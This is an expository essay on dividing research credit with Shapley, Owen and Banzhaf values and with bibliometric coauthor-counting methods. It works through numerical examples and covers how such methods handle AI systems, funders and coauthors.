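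Giving C 16.7 is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much the result depended on each group, because C's availability makes A less important. It is harder to justify as a division of credit, since C's plan was never used. One remedy is to leave C off the list of players and treat its plan as part of the background. Another is to drop symmetry and use a weighted Shapley value, which gives some players more weight than others, but then someone must justify the weights.

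The null player axiom has a similar problem that is easier to fix. A team that tests a promising approach and finds that it fails may add nothing to the final result and so get no credit. If we instead calculate the coalition values from what people could expect at the start, the team gets a positive share because it had a chance of success.

### Running every coalition

A game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, so each extra player doubles the number of coalition values to find. Three players have 8 coalitions, ten have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion. In most research, nobody can observe the values of even eight coalitions, so evaluators have to estimate them.

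In computer-based research, it is sometimes possible to test the value of each coalition directly. Ackölf and Sparks (2026), in *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*, studied a search that ranks seven families of materials by band gap, an electronic property of semiconductors. The players were seven databases of computed band gaps. A coalition's value was how closely the ranking agreed with measured band gaps during the first half of the search budget, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ackölf and Sparks ran all 128 coalitions ten times each. They then split one database in two and ran all 256 coalitions of the resulting eight sources.

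The search reached 0.695 with no databases and 0.751 with all eight sources, so the Shapley values sum to only 0.056. With just the best four sources, it reached 0.879. Adding the other four made the search worse, and the most harmful of these was the block of records for transition-metal oxides and fluorides, with a Shapley value of −0.067.

Measuring counterfactual impact by removing one source at a time from the full set failed to find the problem. Removing any one source made the result worse on average, so a group using this test would have kept all eight. Ackölf and Sparks explain that another source contained records of the same materials, and each of the two hid the harm done by the other. The removal test's rankings were also unstable, with an average correlation of 0.28 between runs, compared with 0.85 for the Shapley rankings.

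A negative Shapley value doesn't necessarily mean that a funder should drop that player. One member of the best four had a Shapley value of −0.009, although this was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. A better method was to remove the least useful source, recalculate, and repeat. This reached the best of all 256 coalitions after four removals, using only an ordinary counterfactual comparison at each step. The materials result is tentative because Ackölf and Sparks chose the eight-source split after seeing the first results.

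The study also contained two databases that ranked the materials identically. The search gave each source one vote, so adding the second copy doubled the weight of their shared ranking, which usually helped because the ranking was good. When Ackölf and Sparks changed the search to count each distinct ranking once, the second copy added nothing to any coalition that already included the first. The two copies still had equal Shapley values, 0.032 each, by symmetry.

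### Sampling the orders

With more players, evaluators estimate the average from a random sample of orders. The idea is almost as old as the value itself: Shapley (1961), in *Values of Large Games, V*, used random sampling for an imaginary horse market with 18 traders, which has 262,144 coalitions. The usual procedure, which *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) sets out formally, has five steps:

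1. Put all the players in a random order, with every order equally likely.
2. Start with the empty coalition and add the players one at a time in that order.
3. Record how much each player changes the coalition's value on joining.
4. Repeat with new random orders until there are m of them.
5. Average each player's recorded contributions.

Suppose we draw four orders for the three groups and get LTE, ETL, TLE and ETL again. The theory group adds 40, 0, 0 and 0, so its estimate is 10. The lab's estimate is 80 and the evaluation group's is 10. The estimates still sum to 100, because the contributions in each order do, but the lab gets 10 points that should go to the theory group.

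The typical error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of m, the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. The theory group adds 0 in half of all orders and 40 in the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 20. The typical error in its estimate is therefore about 20/√m, or 2 after 100 orders and 0.2 after 10,000.

An evaluator who doesn't know the standard deviation can use a guarantee based on the range. Maleki, Tran-Thanh, Hines and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, apply a result from probability theory called Hoeffding's inequality. The number of orders needed is at least:

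m = R² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here R is the gap between the player's largest and smallest marginal contributions, ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For the theory group, R is 40, so to get within 1 point with 95 percent probability we need 1,600 × 3.69 / 2, or about 2,950 orders.

That is unnecessary for a game with six orders, but the formula doesn't contain the number of players. Suppose thirty groups each have marginal contributions between 0 and 40, and we want all thirty estimates to be within 1 point with 95 percent probability. Dividing the 5 percent risk of a larger error among the groups raises the requirement to about 5,700 orders. Each order uses thirty coalition values, so the whole calculation uses about 170,000, compared with about a billion for the exact calculation.

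The guarantee is conservative. If we assume the errors follow a normal distribution, about 1,540 orders are enough for the theory group, instead of 2,950. An earlier method assumed this, but Maleki and colleagues object that the assumption is only approximately true for a finite sample, so the resulting bound can be wrong.

They also propose stratified sampling, which draws separately from coalitions of different sizes. The theory group always adds 0 when it comes first and 40 when it comes last, so its contribution is uncertain only when it comes in the middle. Taking a third of the sample from each position removes the random variation in how often the group comes first or last. In this example, stratified sampling reaches the same accuracy with a third as many orders.

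*Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest application of Shapley values to research, which divided Sapienza University of Rome's score in Italy's national research assessment among 3,562 researchers. A coalition's value was the best total score its members could get by submitting up to two publications each, without using any publication twice. Finding exact Shapley values in games of this type is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

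Most of the saving came from simplifying the problem before sampling. Groups of researchers with no publications in common don't affect each other's contributions, so additivity and the null player axiom allow an evaluator to treat each group as a separate game. After this and similar simplifications, the largest remaining group had 685 researchers and the next largest had 15. For the group of 685, sampling with the range-based guarantee took 11.75 hours to get within 5 percent of the correct values with 99 percent probability. An older sampling method with a weaker formula for the number of orders would have needed about 3.3 years for the same guarantee. The 11.75 hours exclude roughly 160 hours that Lupia and colleagues spent computing minimum values for each researcher, which they needed to express the error as a percentage.

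Sampling more orders can't correct errors in the coalition values. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (2026) estimates coalition values instead of measuring them, and its guarantee separates the error in those estimates from the sampling error. Only the sampling error falls as the number of orders grows. If each coalition value may be wrong by up to 5, a marginal contribution may be wrong by up to 10, because it is the difference between two coalition values. The Shapley value may then also be wrong by up to 10, even after a million orders.

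## Choosing the players and valuing groups that never existed

To calculate Shapley values, an evaluator has to supply a list of players and a value for each coalition of them. Changing the list can alter the shares just as much as changing the coalition values. If a funder and a lab are both necessary for a result worth 100, each gets 50. If the evaluator also lists eight teams whose earlier papers were just as necessary, each of the ten players gets 10.

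### Who counts as a contributor

*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) explores the choice of players through puzzles about drowning puppies. In one, written by Ozzie Gooen, Emma could save 30 of 50 puppies on her own. She calls to a stranger, Phil, and together they save all 50. Phil would have saved none without her call. Emma's Shapley value is therefore the average of 30 and 50, which is 40, and Phil's is the average of 0 and 20, which is 10.

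The post leaves most of the other puzzles unanswered, but the same arithmetic solves them. The values below are numbers of puppies.

| What the other party does | Emma alone | Other party alone | Both | Emma's Shapley value | Other party's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phil shouts for help, then only watches | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Mark's loud phone call draws Emma's attention, but he refuses to help | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
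| A rock splashes into the pond and draws her attention | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Lucy throws 100 puppies into the pond | 0 | −100 | 0 | 50 | −50 |

Phil, Mark and the rock each get 15, because in each case Emma would not have noticed the puppies otherwise. If we don't count the rock as a player, Emma gets 30. Sempere would like a rule that doesn't need to distinguish agents from objects, so that nobody has to decide whether Newton's apple contributed to the law of gravity. The only such rules Sempere offers are useless, such as giving everything a value of zero.

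Knowing what the figure is for can settle many of these cases. A prize committee has a reason to list Phil but not the rock, because a reward may lead Phil to shout again next time. Someone who wants to know how much the rescue depended on luck would list both. Phil's counterpart in research is the colleague who points out an unsolved problem but does none of the work. Whether to list her depends on whether anyone wants to encourage such tips.

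Lucy has to stay on the list of players. Without her, Emma's credit would be 100, although the puppies are no better off than before Lucy arrived. Gooen makes a similar point about a person who kills someone and another who brings the victim back to life. The killer's counterfactual impact is 0 and the rescuer's is +100, so the pair could repeat this a hundred times and claim credit each time. Their Shapley values are −50 and +50, which sum to zero. An evaluator who credits a team for correcting a flawed dataset should also list the group that released it.

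It is harder to decide whether to count people who had other goals. In another of Gooen's puzzles, 29 agents who care only about rescuing a paperclip help Emma save it and 30 puppies. If all 30 rescuers were necessary and we count them all, Emma's share is one puppy. If we leave out the other 29 because they didn't care about puppies, her share is 30. Research has many such contributors, such as companies that sell computing time. If another company would have sold the same time at the same price, it is simplest to subtract the price as a cost and not count the seller as a player. If the aim is to measure dependence, a seller that nobody could replace should be counted, even if it only wanted the money.

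### How far back to go

Gooen jokes that the correct share for Emma is "an infinitesimal fraction" of the puppies, since her parents, their parents and countless others were necessary too. *Shapley Values II* then counts contributions only from the start of the story. Charity work also depends on long chains of people. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* lists some of the people behind a donated bed net: health officials who collect malaria data, local partners who distribute the nets, whoever pays for the distribution, and the people who use them.

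Starting the count at a fixed date is reasonable, but the choice of date affects the total as well as the number of shares. The ten-way split above kept the total at 100, which is usually a mistake. The total should be measured from the *baseline date*, which is when the result would have arrived without any of the listed players.

Suppose a funder and a lab together bring a method forward by three years, with each year worth 10, and neither could have done so alone. They split the 30 equally and get 15 each. If the team behind an earlier paper is also counted as a player, the division changes. Without that paper, the funder and lab would have achieved nothing, and the method would have arrived nine years later than it did. The baseline date therefore moves six years later, and the total rises to 90. The paper's team would have produced 60 without the other two. The remaining 30 required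 all three, so they split it equally, which gives the team 70 and the funder and lab 10 each. The funder's share of the total falls from a half to a ninth, but its credit falls only from 15 to 10.

### Late arrivals and settled decisions

Parfit describes five people who stand on a platform to save a hundred miners when four would have been enough. Sempere credits each person with saving 20 lives if all five arrived together. If the fifth joined after seeing the other four, Sempere gives her no credit and credits the others with 25 lives each. This seems to contradict the claim that the Shapley value ignores the real order of events.

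We can reconcile the two by asking what the fifth person would have done if only three others had been there. If she came only because she saw four people on the platform, she would have stayed away from a group of three, so she adds nothing to any coalition. If she would have stepped in wherever a fourth was needed, she gets 20 even though she came last. Similarly, an evaluator should ask whether a foundation that tops up a fully funded project would have covered a shortfall.

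If the funder has already spent its money and we treat that decision as part of the background, the lab's share rises from 50 to 100. Ord, in a comment that Sempere quotes, suggests this treatment for parties whose decisions are already settled, and it suits a lab deciding what to do next. But using it to divide credit afterwards would again reward parties for waiting until somebody else has paid.

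### Splitting and merging

Suppose the funder splits into two foundations that each pay half the cost, and the project needs both halves. Each of the three necessary players now gets 33.3. The two foundations together get 66.7, compared with 50 for the single funder, and the lab's share falls from 50 to 33.3 even though the money and the work are the same. With nine necessary foundations, the funders' side would get 90.

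Sempere gives a version in which two charities rescue 30 puppies, one pulling them from the water and the other drying them. Each charity gets credit for 15. If the second charity sets up a separate group to fetch the towels, it and the new group together get credit for 20, and the first charity's credit drops to 10.

Agents sometimes gain by merging under Shapley values, although the post concludes that they always have an incentive to split. If any two of three labs could produce a result worth 100, each lab gets 33.3. If two of them merge, the merged lab can produce the result alone and the third adds nothing, so the merged lab gets all 100.

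The difference comes from the pieces used in the proof of Shapley's theorem. If a piece requires s players, two of them together get 2/s of it when they are counted separately and 1/(s − 1) when they are merged into one player. These fractions are equal when s is 2, and the first is larger when s is 3 or more. Players therefore gain by splitting when the pieces that require three or more players are positive, and by merging when those pieces are negative. For the three labs, each pair has a piece worth 100 and the trio has one worth −200, so two labs gain by merging. In the earlier example of the theory group, the lab and the evaluation group, no piece required more than two players, so no merger of two groups would change their combined share.

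Any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry has this problem. It must give three necessary players a third each and two necessary players a half each, so if two of the three merge, their combined share always falls from two thirds to a half. Avoiding this requires giving up one of the two axioms or deciding in advance what counts as one player.

Sempere speculates about the last option, which treats each moment of a person's consciousness as a player. It is meant for cases like that of Peter Parasite, who hears about a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, phones Anna Altruist, and leaves her to supply all the money and work. In another case, Pamela Philanthropist makes the same call but supplies half the money and half the hours. If the players are people, Peter and Pamela each get 50 percent of the credit in their own case, and Anna gets the rest. If we count hours instead,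 ignore the money and allow an hour for the call, Peter gets 1/101 and Pamela 51/101. The drawback is that a researcher who needs 200 hours for a proof gets more credit than one who would have needed 100.

### The Owen and Banzhaf values

In 1977, the mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a value for games with fixed groupings. It averages marginal contributions, as the Shapley value does, but uses only the orders in which members of the same group arrive one after another. With foundations F1 and F2 in one group and the lab L on its own, four orders qualify: F1 F2 L, F2 F1 L, L F1 F2 and L F2 F1. The last to arrive adds 100. The lab comes last in two of the four orders and each foundation in one, so the lab gets 50 and the foundations 25 each.

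A group now gains nothing by listing more members as separate players, but somebody has to decide what the groups are, and members of a large group may do badly. Suppose an independent theorist and a lab's four researchers are all necessary. Each would have a Shapley value of 20. With the lab as one group, the theorist's Owen value is 50 and each researcher's is 12.5. A researcher who left the lab and did the same work as an independent would get 33.3, so there is still an incentive to split into more groups.

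The lawyer John Banzhaf used the Banzhaf value to study voting power in 1965. It doesn't require grouping the players, and it averages a player's marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other players, weighting each coalition equally. With one funder and one lab, the funder adds 0 to the empty coalition and 100 to the lab, so it gets 50. After the funder splits into two foundations, each foundation adds 100 to only one of the four coalitions of the other two players. Each therefore gets 25, and their total is still 50.

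| Method | Single funder | Two foundations together | Lab, after the split | Sum, after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 50 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Owen, foundations grouped | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Banzhaf | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |

The Banzhaf values no longer sum to the total. They sum to about 2 out of 100 when there are ten necessary players, and to 150 when any two of the three labs suffice. Scaling them to 100 brings back the first problem, since each of the three necessary players then gets 33.3. The protection also covers only mergers of two players at a time. If four players are necessary, each gets 12.5, and three of them can raise their combined value from 37.5 to 50 by merging.

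Sempere describes the Banzhaf index as the Shapley value with a different normalising constant, in a simpler domain. The two differ by more than a constant, though. In the earlier example, where either A or C could supply the dataset and only B could supply the method, B's Shapley value is four times A's, but its Banzhaf value is three times A's (75 against 25).

The Owen value is the better of the two remedies for a funder dividing a fixed sum, provided the groups are set before anyone knows the result. The Banzhaf value may suit a study of influence that doesn't need to divide anything.

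### Estimating the missing values

Once the list of players is settled, the evaluator has to estimate the values of coalitions that never existed. Some are easy to estimate, because a coalition without any money or without the only lab that could run the experiment is worth close to 0.

The obvious evidence for a single player's value is their outside option, or what they would have done without the others. An evaluator first has to decide whether to count benefits outside the project. In another of Parfit's cases, four people are all needed to save a hundred lives, but one of them could instead save fifty alone. Sempere counts the fifty as the value of any smaller group that contains her. She then adds 50 if she arrives first, second or third and 100 if she arrives last, which averages to a Shapley value of 62.5. The others get 12.5 each. Without the outside option, all four would get 25.

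That is a good measure of what each person brings to the group, since she gives up the most to join. But it is an odd way to divide credit for the hundred lives, because an option she never took halves her colleagues' shares. To divide credit for a particular paper, we would count only what each coalition would have contributed to that paper's result.

Contributors usually know best what they could have produced without the others, but they also gain by exaggerating it. In the three-group example, if the lab overstates by 15 what it could have produced alone, its share rises by 5, and the theory and evaluation groups lose 2.5 each. It is safer to ask outsiders by what date the lab would have had an equally good method if the evaluation group had never existed.

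Experts will disagree about such questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a way to reduce disagreement while building a benchmark of AI safety research proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better rose from 53 percent before discussion to 68 percent for revised judgments the researchers held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were just misreadings. An evaluator can copy the discussion stage but can't drop the uncertain answers, because the Shapley formula needs a value for every coalition.

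Comparable projects offer some evidence about coalitions that contain several of the players. If other labs tried the same method without outside evaluators, their results suggest what this lab and its theory group would have achieved without them. This estimate is likely to be too high, since labs that failed may not have published.

### Testing how much the guesses matter

Each estimate should come with a range. Suppose the evaluator of the three-group project is sure that the full group's result is worth 100 and that nothing would have happened without the lab, but is unsure about the rest:

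| Coalition | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lab alone | 40 | 20–60 |
| Theory group and lab | 80 | 60–90 |
| Lab and evaluation group | 60 | 50–80 |

If we also assume that an extra group never makes the result worse, the theory group's Shapley value is between 6.7 and 28.3, the lab's between 58.3 and 81.7, and the evaluation group's between 3.3 and 23.3. The lab always has the largest value, but we still can't tell whether the theory group deserves more credit than the evaluation group.

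That comparison depends on two of the estimates, the values of the theory–lab and lab–evaluation coalitions. The theory group's share minus the evaluation group's is half the difference between these values, because the estimate for the lab alone cancels. The evaluator should therefore use any remaining time to work out which partner the lab could more easily have done without.

Sempere suggests averaging the Shapley values over possible scenarios, weighted by their probability. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging each coalition's value first and calculating the Shapley values once gives the same answer, as long as the list of players is fixed. The average doesn't show how much the values vary between scenarios, so a funder should also see the range.

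A single disputed fact can change the whole division, as in the quarrel over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had learned of his progress with Alpöge and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI acknowledged that the methods were similar but denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's. Suppose the two mathematicians would soon have finished anyway, and ignore the short delay. If OpenAI worked independently, either side could have produced the proof alone, so each gets 50. If OpenAI needed their method, it adds nothing to any coalition and gets 0. If the mathematicians would never have finished, OpenAI's share is 100 on Bubeck's account and 50 on Buckmaster's.

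### When nobody has the information

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, doubt that evaluators can find coalition values for many of the causes that matter most. They mainly criticize predicting what the next donation will achieve from what past donations achieved. This works for bed nets, where benefits grow steadily with spending, but fails when nothing happens until support passes a threshold. They agree that the Shapley value handles such cases in principle. For example, a farmer who knows that it takes exactly two people to lift a rock can value every possible team.

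Families may abandon female genital mutilation once enough others have done so, but nobody campaigning against it knows in advance how many is enough. Past campaigns are a poor guide because the threshold probably varies with local attitudes, and some practices, such as footbinding, which existed only in China, have no precedent at all. Côté and Steuwer make an exception for projects with known fixed costs, such as a water treatment plant.

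Their objection is strongest for a donor who must decide before the outcome is known, because the threshold determines whether a donation will achieve anything. It is weaker once a campaign has succeeded, because if a thousand donors gave equal and interchangeable amounts, each receives a thousandth of the credit by symmetry, whether success required 300 of them or 900.

When contributors give different amounts, the division of credit depends on the threshold, the minimum funding the project needed to succeed. Suppose three foundations gave $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000 to a successful project worth 100, and nobody knows the threshold.

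| Money the project needed | Share of the $50,000 donor | Share of the $30,000 donor | Share of the $20,000 donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| $75,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The smallest donor gets no credit at $75,000 because the other two are both necessary and have enough money between them. A project manager could probably say which row is closest, as with the water plant, but a theorem that depended on one good idea may have no budget to look up.

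*From Citations to Contributions* meets the same obstacle with a single article, because a coalition's value would be the worth of a paper written with only some of the article's references, and no such papers exist. It therefore drops the direct Shapley calculation and divides credit according to the article's structure of sections and paragraphs. This is sensible for an article with forty references, which would have more than a trillion coalitions, but a range of Shapley values is still informative when there are three organisations and only a handful of uncertain values.

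### AI systems as players

Researchers have no settled practice for crediting AI systems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from attempts at about 4,000 problems, naming itself as the author and listing no people. A month later Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, while working with Anthropic's model Claude.

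An AI system can pass the test of making a difference. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten failures in other models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' strongest methods reduced the targeted failures significantly. A list of what the result depended on should include the agents, along with the people who chose the failures and the benchmarks.

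Listing an AI system as a player also gives its developer an easy way to gain credit by splitting itself into several players. If a developer and a university group are both necessary for a proof, each gets 50% of the credit. If the developer's model counts as a third necessary player and the developer collects its share, the developer gets 66.7%. Counting each agent in a large team separately would give the developer almost all the credit. An evaluator can avoid this and still show the model's part by using the Owen value, with the developer and all its agents in one group.

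A detailed record of who did what makes the coalition values easier to estimate. The disclosure statement in the mathematics paper *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) names seven lemmas and propositions that AI models proved near the end of the project. The mathematicians had the main ideas by February 2026 and had presented them at conferences before using the models for those proofs. Suppose the mathematicians would have proved the seven results without the models, but the delay would have reduced the project's value from 100 to 98. Suppose also that the models would have produced nothing without the mathematicians. The models' Shapley value is then 1 and the mathematicians' is 99. The statement also calls conversations with ChatGPT in 2025 about existing geometric tools "extremely helpful", but their value is harder to estimate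 because it doesn't list any lemmas that came from them.

The coalition values should be based on the models that the mathematicians had at the time. If a later model could have written the whole paper alone, using it in the calculation would raise the models' share from 1 to 51, even though the actual division of labour was the same.

Another reason not to assume that the AI systems would have succeeded alone is that they may choose projects poorly. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues compared models' choices between safety proposals with researchers' preferences on 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Most models were statistically close to chance. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not the success of the research, and Fable 5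 did better, at 69 percent, on pairs that addressed different questions. Still, an estimate of what a team of agents would have achieved in mid-2026 without human direction should allow for a poor choice of project. The result is also a reason not to rely on a model to set the coalition values. *From Citations to Contributions* does use language models as estimators, but for weighing parts of an existing text, which is easier than judging research that nobody carried out.

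The division of credit for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof depends heavily on which human contributors are listed as players. Douglas and colleagues found that the earlier work behind the proof was not properly credited. If OpenAI is the only player, it gets 100. If the earlier researchers are listed as one group and their work was indispensable, they get 50 between them. The committee might also have a claim, because OpenAI's formal theorem was at first too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. Other experts could probably have written such tests, so the committee's share would be small.

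The earlier researchers' share of 50 assumes that OpenAI's model could not have rediscovered their work. If it had an even chance of doing so in the same time, OpenAI alone would be worth 50 in expectation, so its share would be 75 and theirs 25. OpenAI's value alone is one of the coalition values that somebody might be able to measure. Sempere, discussing how to score forecasters, notes that we can't induce amnesia in people but could in artificial systems. A first step would be to rerun the model without access to the earlier papers, but a fair test would also have to remove them from its training data.

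## How bibliometrics divides credit among coauthors

Hiring committees and university rankings usually rely on bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, which uses data already in databases, such as author lists and citations. They rarely estimate what some of a paper's authors could have achieved without the others. The simplest bibliometric tools are counting methods, which use a paper's author list to give each author a number. In *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970 – 2018*, Gauffriau (2020) found 32 of these methods, all introduced since 1981, but found only three that had been used in four or more research evaluations.

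### One paper with three authors

Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark write a paper together. *Full counting* gives each author one credit, so the paper produces three credits in total. *Fractional counting* divides one credit equally, so each author gets 1/3.

*Harmonic counting* depends on the order of the names. The second author gets half as much credit as the first, and the third author gets a third as much as the first. For three authors, the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 sum to 11/6, and dividing each by 11/6 gives shares of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. *The value and credits of n-authors publications* (Bornmann and Osório, 2018) describes several alternatives, including arithmetic counting, where credit falls in equal steps, and geometric counting, where each author gets twice as much as the next.

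| Method | Adams | Baker | Clark | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Harmonic | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 | 1 |
| Geometric | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1 |

Full counting measures participation. If the paper needed all three authors, each author's counterfactual impact is the whole paper, so a credit of 1 is right for any one of them. But a university that employs both Adams and Baker counts the paper twice if it adds up its staff's credits. Bornmann and Osório point out that full counting also encourages "ghost" coauthors, because adding a name doesn't reduce the other authors' credit.

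Fractional counting assumes equal contributions. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* quotes the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who wanted credit divided equally unless there was evidence against it, partly to deter authors from each claiming the whole paper. But adding a second author halves the first author's credit, which may discourage collaboration. Bornmann and Osório object that papers with more authors tend to attract more citations, so dividing the value of a single-author paper among coauthors gives each too little. This is a good objection to dividing one credit per paper, but it is weaker if an evaluator divides the citations the paper actually received.

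Fractional shares also depend on whether the evaluator divides by author or by institution. If Adams and Baker work at one university and Clark at another, dividing by author gives the universities 2/3 and 1/3, but dividing by institution gives them 1/2 each. Countries can gain by splitting, as players can under the Shapley value. Gauffriau gives the example of a paper with addresses in ten countries, including England, Scotland and Wales. Those three get 3/10 in total, but would get only 1/8 if the evaluator merged them into the United Kingdom.

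Hagen (2008), in *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit*, tested how much the counting method changed the h-index of 20 professors and associate professors at a Norwegian faculty. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. Switching from full to harmonic counting changed the h-index of 16 of the 20, and the highest h-index fell from 20 to 10. Switching from fractional to harmonic counting changed it for only seven. Hagen had no separate record of who had done the work, so the comparison can't show that the harmonic scores were more accurate.

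### When author order misleads

Harmonic counting assumes that the order of the names reflects the size of the contributions. In mathematics, economics, finance and high-energy physics, authors often use alphabetical order instead. If the economists Adams, Baker and Clark contribute equally to eleven papers and list their names alphabetically, harmonic counting gives Adams 6 credits and Clark 2.

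In biomedical research, the last author is often as important as the first. Hagen therefore splits the credit for the top two places equally between the first and last authors and moves everyone between them down one place. Adams and Clark then get 9/22 each and Baker gets 2/11. Clark's share rises from 18 to 41 percent with the same author list, so an evaluator has to know the field's custom before using the order.

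Authors listed later may also do a different kind of work. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) examined the source files of 411,808 papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets authors define their own shortcuts. It used each author's characteristic shortcuts to infer which sections that author wrote. Later authors contributed relatively more to conceptual sections, such as the introduction, and less to technical ones, such as the methods. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025), an earlier version of the study, compared its estimates with editing records from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, and found a rank correlation of 0.6, but it used only 14 records. The method also measures only writing, so it could understate the contribution of someone who ran all the experiments but wrote very little.

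Contributor statements are a more direct source of information about who did what. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) is a standard list of 14 roles, including conceptualization, software, supervision and funding acquisition. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* that 22.5 percent of the 2024 research articles, preprints and conference papers with full text in the Dimensions database used it. Many publishers print the roles only as a sentence at the end of the paper, which makes them hard to collect automatically.

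CRediT solves the problem of alphabetical order, but it doesn't weight the roles. If we count roles, a coauthor who handled the software, data curation, validation and visualisation gets four times as much credit as one whose only role was the central idea. The roles are more useful as evidence for someone making a judgment. According to *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*, researchers in an authorship dispute at the US National Institutes of Health fill in a spreadsheet showing which of the 14 roles each person had. An evaluator estimating coalition values could use the same spreadsheet to see which parts of the work would have been missing without Baker.

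### Whom the field associates with a paper

Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, ignore author order and look at which other papers people cite alongside the one in question. Their reasoning is that if later authors keep citing a paper together with Clark's other work, they probably see it as part of Clark's research programme. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Find all the papers that cite the target paper.
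2. List everything that those papers cite, including the target itself. These are the co-cited papers.
3. For each co-cited paper, count how many of the citing papers cite it. For the target, this is its total number of citations.
4. Divide one credit equally among the authors of each co-cited paper, and keep only the fractions that belong to the target's authors.
5. Multiply each fraction by the count from step 3, add up the results for each author, and scale them to sum to 1.

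Suppose twelve papers cite the paper by Adams, Baker and Clark. Six of them also cite a paper Clark wrote alone, and four also cite one Baker wrote with an outsider. Each of the three authors gets 12 × 1/3 = 4 from their joint paper. Clark gets another 6 from the solo paper, and Baker gets another 4 × 1/2 = 2 from the paper with the outsider. The totals are 4, 6 and 10, so Adams gets 20 percent of the credit, Baker 30 percent and Clark 50 percent, whereas harmonic counting put Adams first and Clark last.

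Shen and Barabási tested the algorithm on 63 multi-author papers that had led to Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine. In 51 of them, or 81 percent, the laureates got the largest shares of the credit. Including single-author papers, where the answer is obvious, raises the figure to 86 percent. The algorithm identified laureates in very different places on the author list. Albert Fert, who shared the 2007 physics prize, was the third of nine authors and got 24 percent of the credit, while none of the others got more than 12 percent.

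The failures show how an author's reputation can carry over from one paper to another. Alexei Filippenko got the largest share of the credit for both papers behind the 2011 physics prize because he coauthored both, although he led neither. On a paper that contributed to Steven Chu's 1997 prize, Arthur Ashkin got 40 percent and Chu 24 percent. Ashkin had developed the underlying technology in earlier papers, which were often cited together with this one. When Shen and Barabási counted only co-cited papers published after the joint paper, Chu got a larger share than Ashkin.

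The Nobel committee's choices are themselves a form of recognition by the field, so agreement with them is good evidence that the algorithm predicts recognition, but much weaker evidence that it finds the person who contributed most. For the paper on the discovery of pulsars, the algorithm gives Antony Hewish, who won the 1974 prize, 25 percent of the credit. Jocelyn Bell, who many scientists think should have shared the prize, gets 19 percent, slightly less than the third author. If the field had undervalued Bell's work, the algorithm would undervalue it too.

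Shen and Barabási accept this limit. They say their method measures perceived rather than actual contribution, and warn that young scientists will score poorly because citations take time to accumulate. They also found that most laureates' shares rose after the prize, although the original work had not changed.

### Why equal sharing is a Shapley value

Karpov (2014), in *Equal weights coauthorship sharing and the Shapley value are equivalent*, proved that fractional counting gives researchers the same credit as the Shapley value in certain games where the players are researchers and the value comes from their papers. Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu (2019), in *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability*, set out two such games. In the "full obligation" game, a coalition gets the value of a paper only if it contains all the paper's authors. In the "full credit" game, it gets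 the whole value if it contains at least one of them.

To prove this, consider a paper worth w with n authors, and suppose all the researchers join in a random order. In the full obligation game, the last of the paper's authors to join adds its whole value. Each author has a 1/n chance of being last, so each has a Shapley value of w/n. In the full credit game, the first of them to join adds the whole value, and each author's chance of being first is also 1/n, so the Shapley value is again w/n. By additivity, a researcher's total is the sum of w/n over all their papers. Someone with a solo paper worth 10, a two-author paper worth 20 and a four-author paper worth 40 gets 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

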